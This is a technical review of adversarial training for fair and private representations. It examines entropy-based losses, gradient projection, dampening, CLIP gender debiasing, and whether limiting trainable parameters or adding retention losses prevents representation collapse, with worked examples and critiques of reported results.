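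| Dataset | Encoder's loss | Target accuracy | New adversary's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Cross-entropy | 74.4% | 80.2% |
| German | Entropy | 86.3% | 72.7% |
| Adult | Cross-entropy | 84.4% | 67.7% |
| Adult | Entropy | 84.6% | 65.5% |
| Yale B | Cross-entropy | 89% | 57% |
| Yale B | Entropy | 89% | 40% |

None of these representations collapsed, but all of them were trained with a target predictor, so we can't tell from these results what the entropy loss would do alone. The improvement on Adult means little, since always answering "man" is right about 67% of the time. Yale B gives clearer evidence. It has five light directions, so chance is about 20%, and the entropy loss brought the adversary's accuracy much closer to that without reducing accuracy on identity.

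### A toy game with nothing to lose

To compare stability, Roy and Boddeti also built a game in which the encoder, adversary and target predictor have one weight each. The input is always x = 1, and each of the four combinations of target and protected label occurs equally often. The stationary point they study has all three weights at zero. With the predictor's weight fixed at zero, they found that the ordinary loss made the encoder and adversary rotate around this point, while the entropy loss made them converge to it. (If the adversary is a plain logistic unit, a direct calculation for the ordinary loss gives at most a quarter circle, ending where the adversary's weight is zero. The encoder still doesn't reach zero.)

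This game cannot test for collapse because every example has the same input x. The representation R is therefore the same for every example, whatever the encoder's weight, even before training begins. The best prediction of either label is always 0.5, so an encoder weight of zero makes neither prediction worse. If the inputs varied, a weight of zero would destroy all the information in them.

### Focal entropy

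*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) adapts the entropy loss to attributes with many values, such as identity. Klein and Nabi split R into a part that later tasks use and a part that absorbs the protected information, then discard the second part. For each input, they find the k most similar attribute values and focus on making the adversary confuse those.

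The main test uses CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures of 100 classes of object, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass is the target and the exact class is protected. The adversary's output should match a distribution that favors the k = 5 similar classes. The paper's text splits the probability evenly between the similar classes and the rest, but the printed formula gives the similar classes 95%, or 0.19 each.

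In this form, focal entropy avoids the problem with constants, because the desired output differs from input to input and a constant R cannot produce different outputs. If the five similar classes are exactly the superclass, the printed formula gives a divergence from the desired output of 0.05 for an R that reveals only the superclass, and 2.65 for a constant R.

However, Klein and Nabi trained with a simplified loss that requires only equal probabilities within the similar group and within the dissimilar group. If the probabilities in each group are rescaled to add up to one, a constant R satisfies this requirement, so the loss no longer protects against collapse.

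On CIFAR-100, focal entropy gave 82% accuracy on the superclass and 16% for the adversary, compared with 70% and 16% for ordinary entropy in the same system. With 82% accuracy on the superclass, 16% is about as low as the adversary can go, because an attacker who identifies the superclass 82% of the time and then picks one of its five classes at random is right 16.4% of the time. Klein and Nabi, like Roy and Boddeti, describe the ideal as 100% on the superclass and 1% for the adversary. This is impossible, since knowing the superclass is enough to guess the class 20% of the time. If the adversary could do no better than 1%, R would have lost the superclass too.

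Klein and Nabi also report leading results on German, Adult and Yale B, including 90% accuracy on identity and only 20% for the adversary on Yale B. In those tests they set k to the number of attribute values, which puts all values in one group and reduces the method to ordinary entropy. The gains must therefore come from something else, perhaps the split representation.

Another problem is that their figures for MaxEnt-ARL don't match those Roy and Boddeti reported. On German, they list 72% target accuracy and 80% adversary accuracy, where the original figures were 86.3% and 72.7%. On Yale B, they list 57% adversary accuracy instead of 40%. By the original figures, their own method's 80% target accuracy on German is lower than MaxEnt-ARL's.

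### Gradient projection

Zhang and colleagues changed the update instead of the loss. They removed the overlap between the two losses' gradients (the projection), so improving the prediction can't outweigh the attempt to raise the adversary's loss. A small enough step then never helps the current adversary. But removing the projection doesn't limit how high the adversary's loss can go, so flipping is still rewarded.

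A change of sign does not always mean flipping. In one of their simulations, the inputs are the protected variable r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u, which averages one unit higher when r = 1. An ordinary model predicted from roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. After debiasing, it used 0.6u − 0.6r, plus a constant. This negative weight on r exactly cancels the average difference in u, so the result is independent of r, whereas a much larger negative weight would have been a flip.

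Zhang and colleagues call the method "often touchy" and say that badly chosen settings quickly lead to divergence. On the Adult data, they aimed for equal error rates between men and women with the same true income label. At first, the runs got stuck in local minima and often ended closer to statistical parity instead. They solved this by increasing α in proportion to √t and shrinking the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step count. The model then missed 44.6% of female high earners and 43.5% of male high earners, compared with 44.9% and 36.7% without debiasing. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

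The projection does not guarantee that training avoids collapse. The convergence proof allows a constant predictor, and the mode collapse that Fairlearn reports happened with an implementation of this update.

### Dampening and stacking

Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, addresses the balance between the two players directly. Dampening measures how much better the adversary does than always guessing the most common value:

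$$d = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{accuracy} - \text{guessing accuracy})}{1 - \text{guessing accuracy}}$$

If a batch is half men and half women and the adversary is right 80% of the time, d = 0.6. The algorithm scales the adversarial part of the encoder's update by d, and slows the adversary's learning as d rises. When the adversary is no better than guessing, d is zero and the encoder trains as an ordinary autoencoder, learning only to let a decoder reconstruct the input. d is also zero when the adversary is mostly wrong, so the encoder isn't rewarded for flipping the adversary's predictions so that most are wrong.

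Stacking repeats the process. After a round of training, the algorithm freezes the encoder and trains a new one on top of it.

Knobbout tested both on 25,000 film reviews, where the protected attribute was the review's sentiment, and on handwritten digits, where it was whether the digit was an eight. The figures are the accuracies of a new neural-network classifier, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Reviews (guessing: 50%) | Digits (guessing: 90%) |
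|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 81% | 99% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 69% | 95% |
| Dampening, one encoder | 61% | 98% |
| Dampening, three stacked encoders | 53% | 93% |

Dampening alone hid the eights less well than ordinary training, so stacking was essential there. On the reviews, the new method's results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 or 4 points instead of 12. Its reconstructions were better on both datasets. The table uses α = 1 for ordinary training. Knobbout found that no other value did better on both measures, except where training produced a trivial representation that either hid nothing or was constant.

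Dampening can help an encoder leave a constant representation, but only because of the reconstruction loss. At a constant R, the adversary can only guess, so d = 0 and only the reconstruction loss determines the next step. Without a retention loss, the encoder would have no gradient there and R would stay constant. Stacking adds a separate risk, because later encoders cannot recover any information, useful or protected, that a frozen encoder has discarded. In Knobbout's tests, each added encoder made reconstruction worse.

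## What happened when CLIP was trained only to defeat an adversary?

In 2022, Berg and colleagues trained different parts of CLIP to stop an adversary from guessing people's gender, and some runs had no other goal. In the run that changed the most parameters, CLIP lost most of its ability to recognize images. Its search results also became almost completely sorted by gender. That would not happen if every image had the same score, so the results fit label flipping better than total collapse.

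### How the experiment worked

The model was ViT-B/16, a 2021 version of CLIP with 12 layers in each encoder. CLIP scored how similar each face photograph was to ten queries of the form "A photo of a [word] person", using the words good, evil, smart, dumb, attractive, unattractive, lawful, criminal, friendly and unfriendly. Berg and colleagues took these words from a psychological test of implicit associations and avoided any linked to gender or a facial expression, such as "handsome" or "happy". They treated the queries as neutral, so men and women should get similar scores. They accepted that a model should favor one gender for other queries, such as "19th century dockworker".

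The adversary received only the ten scores, so they served as R. With ten inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and two outputs, it had 1,474 parameters. Berg and colleagues expected even this small network to find any linear relationship between the scores and gender, and any reasonable non-linear one.

The adversary first trained alone for two passes through the data. CLIP and the adversary then took turns, each training for ten batches of 256 photographs while the other stayed fixed. The adversary's learning rate was ten times CLIP's (0.0002 against 0.00002). A run was supposed to stop early if CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 or its top-five recall on Flickr-1k fell below half its original value. Top-five recall is the share of captions for which the right photograph ranks in the top five.

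The faces came from FairFace, a set of 108,501 images with labels for gender, age and seven racial groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, say they collected the images from a Flickr dataset, so Berg and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they describe the faces as computer-generated and count this as a privacy advantage. CLIP was trained on one part of FairFace and tested for bias on another.

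These runs used only the adversary's loss. Berg and colleagues' main method adds CLIP's original contrastive loss, which prevented most of the damage. They also tried penalizing distance from the original embeddings, but this did not help.

### The warning about collapse

Berg and colleagues warn twice about identical scores. The second time, they explain that they trained only a few parameters because unconstrained training "can simply collapse all embeddings".

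The warning is correct in theory, but the paper does not show collapse happening. It does not report the spread of the scores, the distances between embeddings, or the adversary's loss during training. The evidence on collapse is indirect and comes from two bias measures and the performance tests.

### MaxSkew and NDKL

Both bias measures come from Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, who developed them for LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. Skew compares a group's share of the top k results with a target share:

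$$\text{Skew}_a@k = \ln\frac{\text{share of group } a \text{ in the top } k}{\text{target share of group } a}$$

MaxSkew@k is the highest skew of any group. Suppose the qualified candidates for a job are 40% men and 60% women, and the top 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. The skew is ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.693 for men and ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.288 for women, so MaxSkew@100 is 0.288. (Geyik and colleagues print −0.3 for the men, which is the base-10 logarithm.)

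Berg and colleagues ranked the test photographs by their similarity to each query, computed MaxSkew for the top 1,000, and averaged it over the queries. If the target is half men and half women, a top 1,000 with 500 of each scores 0. One with 631 men and 369 women scores 0.233, and one with a single gender scores the maximum, ln 2 (0.693).

NDKL, short for normalized discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence, looks at every position in the list instead of one cutoff. It compares the mix of groups in the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on with the target, and takes a weighted average that counts the early positions more:

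$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{mix in the top } i\,\|\,\text{target}\big)$$

N is the length of the list and Z is the sum of the weights. For four photographs ranked man, man, woman, woman, with a target of half men and half women, the divergences are 0.693, 0.693, 0.057 and 0, and the weights are 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431. This gives an NDKL of 0.452. The order man, woman, man, woman gives 0.282.

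Putting the two women first gives 0.452 again. As Geyik and colleagues point out, NDKL does not show which group has the advantage. With two groups and an even target, MaxSkew doesn't either. Both measures depend only on the order of the photographs, so dividing every difference between scores by a thousand would not change either measure.

Berg and colleagues chose these measures over WEAT, an older test that compares embeddings directly, because small changes in a query's wording could reverse the sign of a WEAT score. MaxSkew was still in use in 2025, when *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver) reported it for CLIP models on balanced FairFace images.

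### Results with the adversary's loss alone

The table gives the published figures for each part of CLIP that Berg and colleagues trained. The third column and the last row are calculations added here for comparison. Both assume an even target, and the last row also assumes that tied photographs appear in random order.

| Part trained | MaxSkew@1000 | Larger gender's share of the top 1,000 | NDKL | Flickr top-five recall | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
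|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 0.233 | 63% | 0.103 | 86.1% | 66.5% |
| Prompt tokens | 0.073 | 54% | 0.021 | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Projection layers | 0.642 | 95% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 40.6% |
| Text encoder | 0.691 | 99.8% | 0.688 | 67.8% | 43.4% |
| "Full finetuning" | 0.688 | 99.5% | 0.664 | 18.6% | 6.6% |
| Constant scores | about 0.025 | 51% | about 0.01 | 0.5% | 1% |

Only the prompt tokens, two learned vectors placed in front of each query, reduced the bias. They also lowered performance somewhat, though part of that drop was present before training began. The other three runs made gender bias far worse. For comparison, the nine pretrained models that Berg and colleagues tested had MaxSkew values between 0.185 and 0.292.

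The name "full finetuning" is misleading. According to an appendix, Berg and colleagues trained combinations of the last three layers of each encoder and the two projection layers, which map each encoder's output into the shared space. The "full finetuning" row therefore seems to describe all of these parts trained together, about 25% of the parameters. They chose not to train the entire model, partly because they expected a large loss of feature quality, so the paper has no result for that case.

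That run also ended far below the early-stopping threshold, with the model keeping about a tenth of its original CIFAR-100 accuracy and a fifth of its Flickr recall. The model may have broken down between two checks, or the early-stopping rule may not have applied to this run. The paper says only that performance fell "very quickly" when larger parts of the model could change.

The prompt tokens had mixed effects on other tests. On UTKFace, another set of face photographs, MaxSkew for gender fell by 37% from an already low 0.034, but NDKL rose by 17%. On FairFace, training against gender also reduced MaxSkew for race by 40%, from 0.549 to about 0.33. Berg and colleagues find this encouraging, but it could also mean that the queries had become less informative about people in general, since the same tokens reduced performance on both general tests.

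### Was the target really even?

The third column of the table depends on the target, which Berg and colleagues do not state for these runs. When they explain the measure, they use 50% for each gender as an example. Hoepfinger (2023), in *Racial and Intersectional Debiasing of Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, noticed the omission and ran Berg and colleagues' public evaluation code twice, once with equal shares for every group as the target and once with each group's actual share of the dataset.

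The choice of target made a large difference for race. A version of CLIP that Berg and colleagues had debiased for gender showed 17% less racial skew than the original with equal shares as the target, but 56% more with the dataset's shares. For gender, both targets gave the same result to four decimal places (0.1915 for the original CLIP), which implies that the test photographs were almost exactly half men and half women.

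Hoepfinger's 0.1915 is lower than the paper's 0.233, so the two evaluations must have differed. The published figures also support an even target. If the target had been 53% men and 47% women, a top 1,000 consisting only of men would have scored 0.635. Three results in the table are higher than that, so they would have to come from an excess of women. A score of 0.688 would mean that women made up about 94% of the top results.

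Hoepfinger also found that the debiased model reduced gender skew by 51%, not the 69% reported in the paper. The gap is probably due to a difference in models rather than a failed replication. The model that Berg and colleagues released has a listed MaxSkew of 0.113, which matches their run with the contrastive loss added. The paper reports a 52% reduction for that run.

The NDKL figures suggest that Berg and colleagues computed that measure on only part of the list of photographs. On a list of ten thousand, half men and half women, ranking all of one gender above the other would give an NDKL of only about 0.44, because the second half of the list brings the overall mix back towards even. Three of the published figures are higher, which makes sense if the list was shorter, presumably the same top 1,000, where the maximum is again 0.693. A value of 0.664 then means that one gender dominated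 the results from the top of the list down.

### Collapse or label flipping?

Berg and colleagues do not discuss whether these runs show label flipping. What follows is an inference from their figures.

The sorting in the "full finetuning" run must have affected nearly every query. The bias test used 33 words in eight sentence templates, which makes 264 queries if Berg and colleagues combined them all. Since no query can score above 0.693, two queries with perfectly balanced results would bring the average down to 0.688, even if the other 262 were perfectly sorted. The sorting also extended to queries not used in training, since 23 of the 33 words were not in the training queries.

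Constant scores would give a very different MaxSkew, about 0.025, unless the program left tied photographs in file order and the files happened to be stored by gender. Performance was terrible for CLIP, at 6.6% on CIFAR-100 and 18.6% on Flickr-1k, but well above guessing, so the embeddings still differed from one another.

The text-encoder run is even harder to explain as total collapse. Training did not change the image encoder, so the image embeddings stayed the same, and CLIP kept 79% of its original Flickr recall. Yet the sorting by gender was more complete than in any other run.

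The text encoder could have defeated the adversary there just by making the ten query vectors perpendicular to the difference between men and women in the image embeddings. Instead, the query vectors lined up with that difference so closely that it decided the ranking, and "a photo of a good person" in effect became a search for men, or for women. This can happen while most other features survive, so the sorting by gender in the "full finetuning" run was probably a separate problem from its loss of features.

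Label flipping would explain how training against an adversary could strengthen the signal it was meant to remove. CLIP took ten steps in a row against a fixed adversary, so it could overshoot, and the adversary then had ten batches to catch up. If the swings grew, as in the earlier two-weight example, the scores would clearly reveal gender at almost any moment.

Limited adversary capacity is a less likely explanation. When a single score puts almost only one gender in the top 1,000, a network with two hidden layers should easily be able to use that score to predict gender. The adversary may have learned too slowly to keep up with CLIP.

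The evidence for flipping is still incomplete. Flipping implies that the favored gender changes during training, but neither measure shows which gender is favored, and the paper gives only one set of figures per run. The final models might have reversed CLIP's original bias or exaggerated it.

A sign error in the code could also have produced these results, because a CLIP trained to help the adversary would also sort people by gender. The paper's formula for the combined loss adds the adversary's loss, but it should subtract it if CLIP is meant to minimize the total. However, training the prompt tokens on the same objective reduced the bias, so the code was probably correct.

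Near-total collapse is harder to rule out for the "full finetuning" run. Its image embeddings could have shrunk towards a single point, leaving small differences that mostly followed gender. Neither bias measure depends on the size of the differences, so both would give the same values if the gap between men and women had instead grown very large. Comparing the spread of the similarity scores before and after training would distinguish the two cases.

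## Does limiting which parameters can change prevent collapse?

Freezing most of a model rules out total collapse only if no setting of the trainable parameters makes the representation constant. This depends more on where those parameters are than on how many there are. Learned prompt tokens leave CLIP's image embeddings intact, but they can still ruin its text queries. In tests on language models, accuracy held up regardless of how many parameters could change, probably because training also included a retention loss.

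### Which functions can training reach?

Let θ₀ be the frozen parameters of an encoder and δ the k parameters that can change. Training can reach only the functions in the set

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, f(\cdot\,;\theta_0,\delta) : \delta \in \mathbb{R}^k \,\}$$

If no function in this set is constant, total collapse is impossible, whatever the loss. Collapse can be possible with a small k and impossible with a large one, as two examples show (both worked out for this report, not taken from published results). A single trainable number that multiplies the finished representation allows collapse, because training can set it to zero. A trainable rotation of a 512-number representation has 130,816 free parameters but can never cause collapse, because a rotation is reversible.

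For the same reason, a rotation can't hide gender. Any reversible change leaves I(R;S) unchanged, so a good enough adversary will predict gender as well as before. A trainable part that can remove gender must be able to discard information, which may include useful information.

CLIP's projection layers can discard nearly all the information in their inputs. Each layer is a matrix W that turns a feature vector h into Wh, which CLIP then scales to length 1. If some direction v has a positive dot product with every h, then setting W = uvᵀ makes every Wh a positive multiple of u, so all inputs have the same vector after scaling. The linear correction that DeAR adds to CLIP's image vectors can also make the output constant, by cancelling the original vector.

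Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how much rank a single weight matrix can lose, but it doesn't protect a whole network from collapse. It keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and adds a learned matrix of rank at most r, so the sum has rank at least rank(W₀) − r. If W₀ is 768 by 768 with full rank and r = 8, the sum has rank at least 760. However, even a rank-one update with very large entries can add a huge multiple of one vector to every input's features. A later normalization step then shrinks the differences between inputs in every other direction towards zero. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) penalizes adapter matrices whose columns deviate from unit length, which should make this kind of collapse harder.

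### Two prompt tokens in CLIP

Berg and colleagues trained two prompt tokens of 512 numbers each and froze the rest of CLIP. The table compares this with the other parts they tried training. The counts come from the layer widths, and the fourth is slightly below the 25% they report.

| Trainable part of CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompt tokens | 1,024 | 0.0007% |
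| Both projection layers | 655,360 | 0.4% |
| Last three layers of the text encoder | about 9.5 million | 6% |
| Last three layers of both encoders, and the projections | about 31 million | 21% |
| Everything | about 150 million | 100% |

Since the image encoder is frozen, the image embeddings keep all their information. The tokens P can only move the text vectors. The score for image x and query m is

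$$s_m(x) = v(x)\cdot t_m(P)$$

where v(x) is the image's vector and t_m the query's. Let d be the average vector for men minus the average vector for women. The average difference between men's and women's scores on query m is then d · t_m. It is zero whenever t_m is perpendicular to d, which leaves 511 of the 512 dimensions free for other information. Useful text vectors with no average gap therefore exist, though two tokens may not be able to reach them for every query.

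A text vector that gives every image the same score is harder to find, because it would have to be perpendicular to every difference between image vectors. If those differences span the whole space, no CLIP text vector can do this, since only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them and CLIP's text vectors always have length 1. However, a text vector along a direction in which the image vectors barely vary would give every image nearly the same score.

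A more plausible failure is that all queries end up with nearly the same text vector. This could happen if the learned tokens attracted most of the text encoder's attention, so that the words of the query hardly mattered. If the shared vector were also perpendicular to d, the adversary would receive ten nearly identical numbers that revealed little about gender. "A photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" would match any picture about equally well, so CLIP would classify images at close to chance. The image embeddings would be unchanged, and deleting the tokens would restore the original CLIP.

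Berg and colleagues' prompt run stayed far from that point. Their other runs suggest that the number of trainable parameters doesn't predict the damage well. Training only the projection layers reduced accuracy more than training the text encoder, which had about 14 times as many trainable parameters, possibly because training the projection layers changes the image vectors and training the text encoder does not. But a few single runs can't separate the effect of which parameters are trained from the effect of how many.

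### The cost of adding untrained tokens

Merely inserting the tokens caused part of the damage in the prompt run. Berg and colleagues initialized the tokens as padding vectors and measured CLIP's performance before any training.

| Tokens in front of the query | Flickr top-five recall | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 66.5% |
| One, untrained | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Two, untrained | 70.1% | 59.4% |
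| Three, untrained | 64.5% | 58.5% |
| Two, after adversarial training | 64.2% | 54.3% |

Putting two untrained tokens after the query instead gave 68.7% recall, and three gave 57.0%. Even padding takes up positions in the sentence and can draw some of the encoder's attention, which may be why it changes the text vectors.

On Flickr, with two tokens in front, recall fell by 15.8 points before training and by another 5.9 during it, so 73% of the loss came before training. On CIFAR-100 the figure is 58%. Berg and colleagues conclude that the tokens, not the adversary, reduced performance. This seems too strong, since 27% of the loss on Flickr and 42% on CIFAR-100 came during training. They also report that other starting values for the tokens made a difference only at the start of training. If that holds for runs with the adversary alone, starting values that caused a smaller initial drop would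 not have led to a better model, and the initial drop is not really the cause of the final one.

### Damage from small changes

Training only a small part of a model can do a lot of harm, even without an adversary. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) froze both CLIP encoders and learned a prompt of twelve vectors for recognizing blond hair in CelebA, a set of face photographs. Most blond people in the set are women, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. The key measure is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and hair color.

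With an ordinary written prompt, CLIP's accuracy was 82.9% on the worst group and 85.8% overall. Ordinary prompt tuning raised overall accuracy to 94.4% but cut worst-group accuracy to 23.9%. Jiang and colleagues then gave more weight to groups that were small or often misclassified, using CLIP's predictions of gender instead of human labels. This raised worst-group accuracy to 88.4%, with 89.7% overall. Both tuning methods trained the same kind of prompt on the same frozen encoders, so the difference came from the loss.

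Freezing a whole encoder doesn't guarantee a useful model either. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) changed one of CLIP's two encoders at a time, keeping the other frozen, and tested whether the model could tell people's gender in photographs of them at work. One method fine-tunes a copy of the model on stereotypical pictures, then subtracts part of the weight change from the original. On photographs of two people, applying this to the text encoder alone cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 30 percentage points to 8, but the model's accuracy fell from 56% to 6%.

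### Tests with different numbers of trainable parameters

*ADEPT* (2022) compares training a small number of parameters with full fine-tuning under the same losses. Its fairness loss pushes male and female words to lie at similar distances from neutral words such as "science". Giving every word the same embedding would minimize this loss, so it has the same trivial solution as the adversarial loss. A second loss keeps the model's hidden states close to those of the original model.

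The model is BERT-large, a language model with 335 million parameters. The prompt has 40 tokens but 1.97 million trainable numbers, apparently because each of the 24 layers gets two sets of its own. StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a meaningful completion to an irrelevant one. The original model scored 84.2, the version with learned prompts 83.9, and the fully fine-tuned version 84.4. An older method that fine-tuned the whole model with different losses scored only 58.0, so the choice of losses mattered far more here than the number of trainable parameters. The prompts reduced stereotyping more than full fine-tuning did. On a stereotype score where 50 is ideal, the original model had 58.2, the prompt version 55.4, and the fully fine-tuned version 57.7.

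*An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) also found that training a small set of parameters reduced stereotypes in BERT and GPT-2 as well as or better than full fine-tuning. The smallest set was a 16-token prompt with 12,288 parameters. This work did not use an adversary either.

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) ran a closer test in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*. They trained BERT-Base, which has about 110 million parameters, to predict people's jobs from biographies while an adversary tried to detect gender. They separately trained it to classify tweets as hateful or not while the adversary tried to distinguish African American from White American dialect. Their own method let the adversary's loss change at most 1% of the weights. All versions kept a task loss. The last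 two columns give the balanced accuracy of new classifiers trained on the finished representations, where guessing gives 50%.

| What the adversary's loss could change | Job accuracy | Gender detected | Dialect detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no adversary) | 84.1% | 67.2% | 93.0% |
| The whole model | 84.2% | 56.9% | 84.5% |
| One small added network (an adapter) | 84.6% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
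| At most 1% of weights, others frozen | 84.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| At most 1% of weights, while the task loss trained the others | 84.2% | 53.7% | 75.4% |

Accuracy at predicting jobs was almost the same in every row. Since the model didn't collapse even when all of it could change, this test can't show that restriction prevents collapse. The smaller trainable parts removed less gender information unless the task loss was also training the rest of the model. In a third task, on tweets, this combined setup hid the author's gender about as well as full fine-tuning did, with changes to 0.01% of the weights (about 11,000).

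On the dialect data, by contrast, full fine-tuning left the most information behind. Hauzenberger and colleagues urge caution because results on that dataset varied a lot. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, used the same data and model and got the opposite order. New classifiers detected dialect 73.0% of the time after full fine-tuning and 78.0% with a single adapter. These results show no clear relationship between the number of trainable parameters and how much information is removed.

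Kumar and colleagues also built a system in which one adapter learns the task, another (the debiasing adapter) learns only to defeat the adversary, and a final layer then learns to mix their outputs using both losses. On the biographies, the mixture predicted jobs with 84.9% accuracy, and new classifiers detected gender 58.9% of the time. These figures describe only the mixture, so they can't rule out that the debiasing adapter collapsed to a constant, because the final layer could still have taken useful information from the task adapter. Apart from Berg and colleagues' runs, there seems to be no published test that varies the number of trainable parameters under the adversary's loss alone.

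*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent difference in fairness between LoRA without an adversary and full fine-tuning. *FairLoRA* (2024) reports the same for vision models, even at the lowest rank it tested.

### What stays in the frozen part

The prompt method changes only the scores, so anyone with access to CLIP's image embeddings can still train a classifier to read gender from them. Kavuri and colleagues saw a similar limit when they fine-tuned CLIP on pictures that contradict stereotypes. On photographs of two people, changing only the text side cut the gender gap from 30 points to 17, while changing only the image side cut it to 8. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases.

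*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* trains a model to classify tweets as happy or sad, and an adversary to predict the author's race, as inferred from dialect. A frozen encoder turns each tweet into 2,304 numbers, which feed into two trainable layers with about 780,000 parameters. The adversary takes the last hidden layer as input.

| Training | Sentiment accuracy | Race detected from hidden layer | Race detected from output |
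|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 84.5% | 61.1% |

The hidden layer revealed race almost as well as before, although the output revealed less. The paper attributes this partly to the frozen encoder, and argues that the pretrained model itself must be trained against the adversary for the hidden layer to have any chance of being truly unbiased.

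That doesn't quite follow, because the two trainable layers could have kept only what the output needs, and the hidden layer would then have leaked no more than the output did. A different method in the same paper, which repeatedly removes the directions a linear classifier uses to detect race, reduced detection to 66.6% with the encoder still frozen, though sentiment accuracy fell to 68.5%. The adversary may have learned too slowly. Its learning rate was a tenth of the main model's, whereas the learning rate of Berg and colleagues' adversary was ten times CLIP's.

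Placing adapters inside the model gives adversarial training more parameters to adjust. Kamalaruban and colleagues added them to an image classifier with 86 million frozen parameters, and adversarial training improved some fairness measures in some cases. A loss that kept the task adapter's weights different from those of an adapter trained to detect the protected attribute worked more consistently.

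In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters in the language model Llama-3.1-8B to summarize hospital records while an adversary tried to detect the patient's recorded race. The adversary read the model's internal vector for the last token of the prompt. After training, new classifiers could detect race from that vector only slightly better than chance, and the summaries remained about as good. But race was still much easier to detect from the average of the vectors for all the prompt's tokens, which the adversary had not seen. The trade-off between summary quality and hiding race did not improve steadily during training, so they chose among saved versions of the model by testing them on separate data.

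## Does training on a useful task at the same time prevent collapse?

Training on a useful task at the same time usually prevents total collapse, because a constant representation scores badly on any retention loss. But a retention loss protects only the information it measures, and how well it does so depends on its weight. Feutry and colleagues' model had a target loss and still collapsed at a high α. For CLIP, adding the original contrastive loss repaired nearly all the damage from adversarial training but also undid about a quarter of the reduction in bias.

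### What each retention loss keeps

Target prediction trains a representation to predict one label. Reconstruction trains it to keep the information a decoder needs to rebuild the whole input. Image-text matching, CLIP's original training loss, trains the vectors of an image and its caption to be more similar to each other than to those of the other captions and images in the batch.

Suppose the input records three independent facts about a person, each evenly split: gender, skill and whether they speak French. Gender is the protected attribute and skill is the target. This worked example shows the lowest loss each network could reach:

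| R | Adversary | Target prediction | Reconstruction | Reconstruction, decoder also given gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, skill and French | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill and French | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Skill | 0.693 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Constant | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.079 | 1.386 |

All three losses rule out the constant as the best answer here. The first three rows have the same target-prediction loss, so R can lose French without increasing that loss, which matters if someone later needs French. Ordinary reconstruction keeps French, but removing gender raises the reconstruction loss by 0.693, so removal improves the overall objective only if the adversary's weight is larger than the reconstruction weight. If the decoder receives gender separately, this conflict disappears, and the second row is best for both reconstruction and removing gender.

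Training CLIP to match images with text preserves the features that distinguish each image or caption from the others in its batch. Zero-shot classification and search depend on these features. However, captions often mention a man or a woman, so the loss also encourages CLIP to retain gender information. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) tries to preserve image-text matching by aligning the biases in the image and text embeddings, then removing them from both.

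### Edwards and Storkey's full loss

Edwards and Storkey combined reconstruction and target prediction with the adversary. If λ_X and λ_Y are the weights on the two retention losses, the encoder minimizes

$$\lambda_X\,C(X,R) + \lambda_Y\,E(Y,R) - \alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

where C is the decoder's squared error and E is the target predictor's cross-entropy. (They print a plus sign before the last term, because they define it as the negative of the adversary's cross-entropy.) Setting a weight to zero has these effects:

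- With α = 0, nothing hides S, and the model is an ordinary autoencoder with a classifier attached.
- With λ_X = 0, R needs to keep only what helps to predict Y. This suits a representation with a single use.
- With λ_Y = 0, training needs no target labels. This suits cases where there is no particular task.
- With λ_X = λ_Y = 0, a constant R is a perfect solution again.

On the Adult data and hospital records, Edwards and Storkey fixed λ_X at 0.05 and tried 100 random model settings, with α up to 50 and λ_Y up to 10. On Adult, the parity gap fell roughly linearly as α grew relative to λ_Y, then levelled off.

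They set λ_Y to zero in another experiment, which removed text from photographs of faces. The adversary was trained to predict from the decoder's output picture whether the original had contained text. The model produced plausible faces without the text. Besides relying on reconstruction to prevent collapse, it copied each 5 × 5 patch of the picture unchanged unless a separate classifier rated the patch as likely to contain text, so most of the picture could not collapse.

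### Giving the decoder the protected attribute

If the input X determines S, as a picture of a digit determines which digit it is, the uncertainty left for a decoder that sees only R splits into two parts:

$$H(X\mid R) = H(S\mid R) + H(X\mid R,S)$$

When R hides S completely, the first part equals H(S), so this decoder cannot rebuild the input perfectly. For a decoder that also receives S, only the second part remains, and it can be zero.

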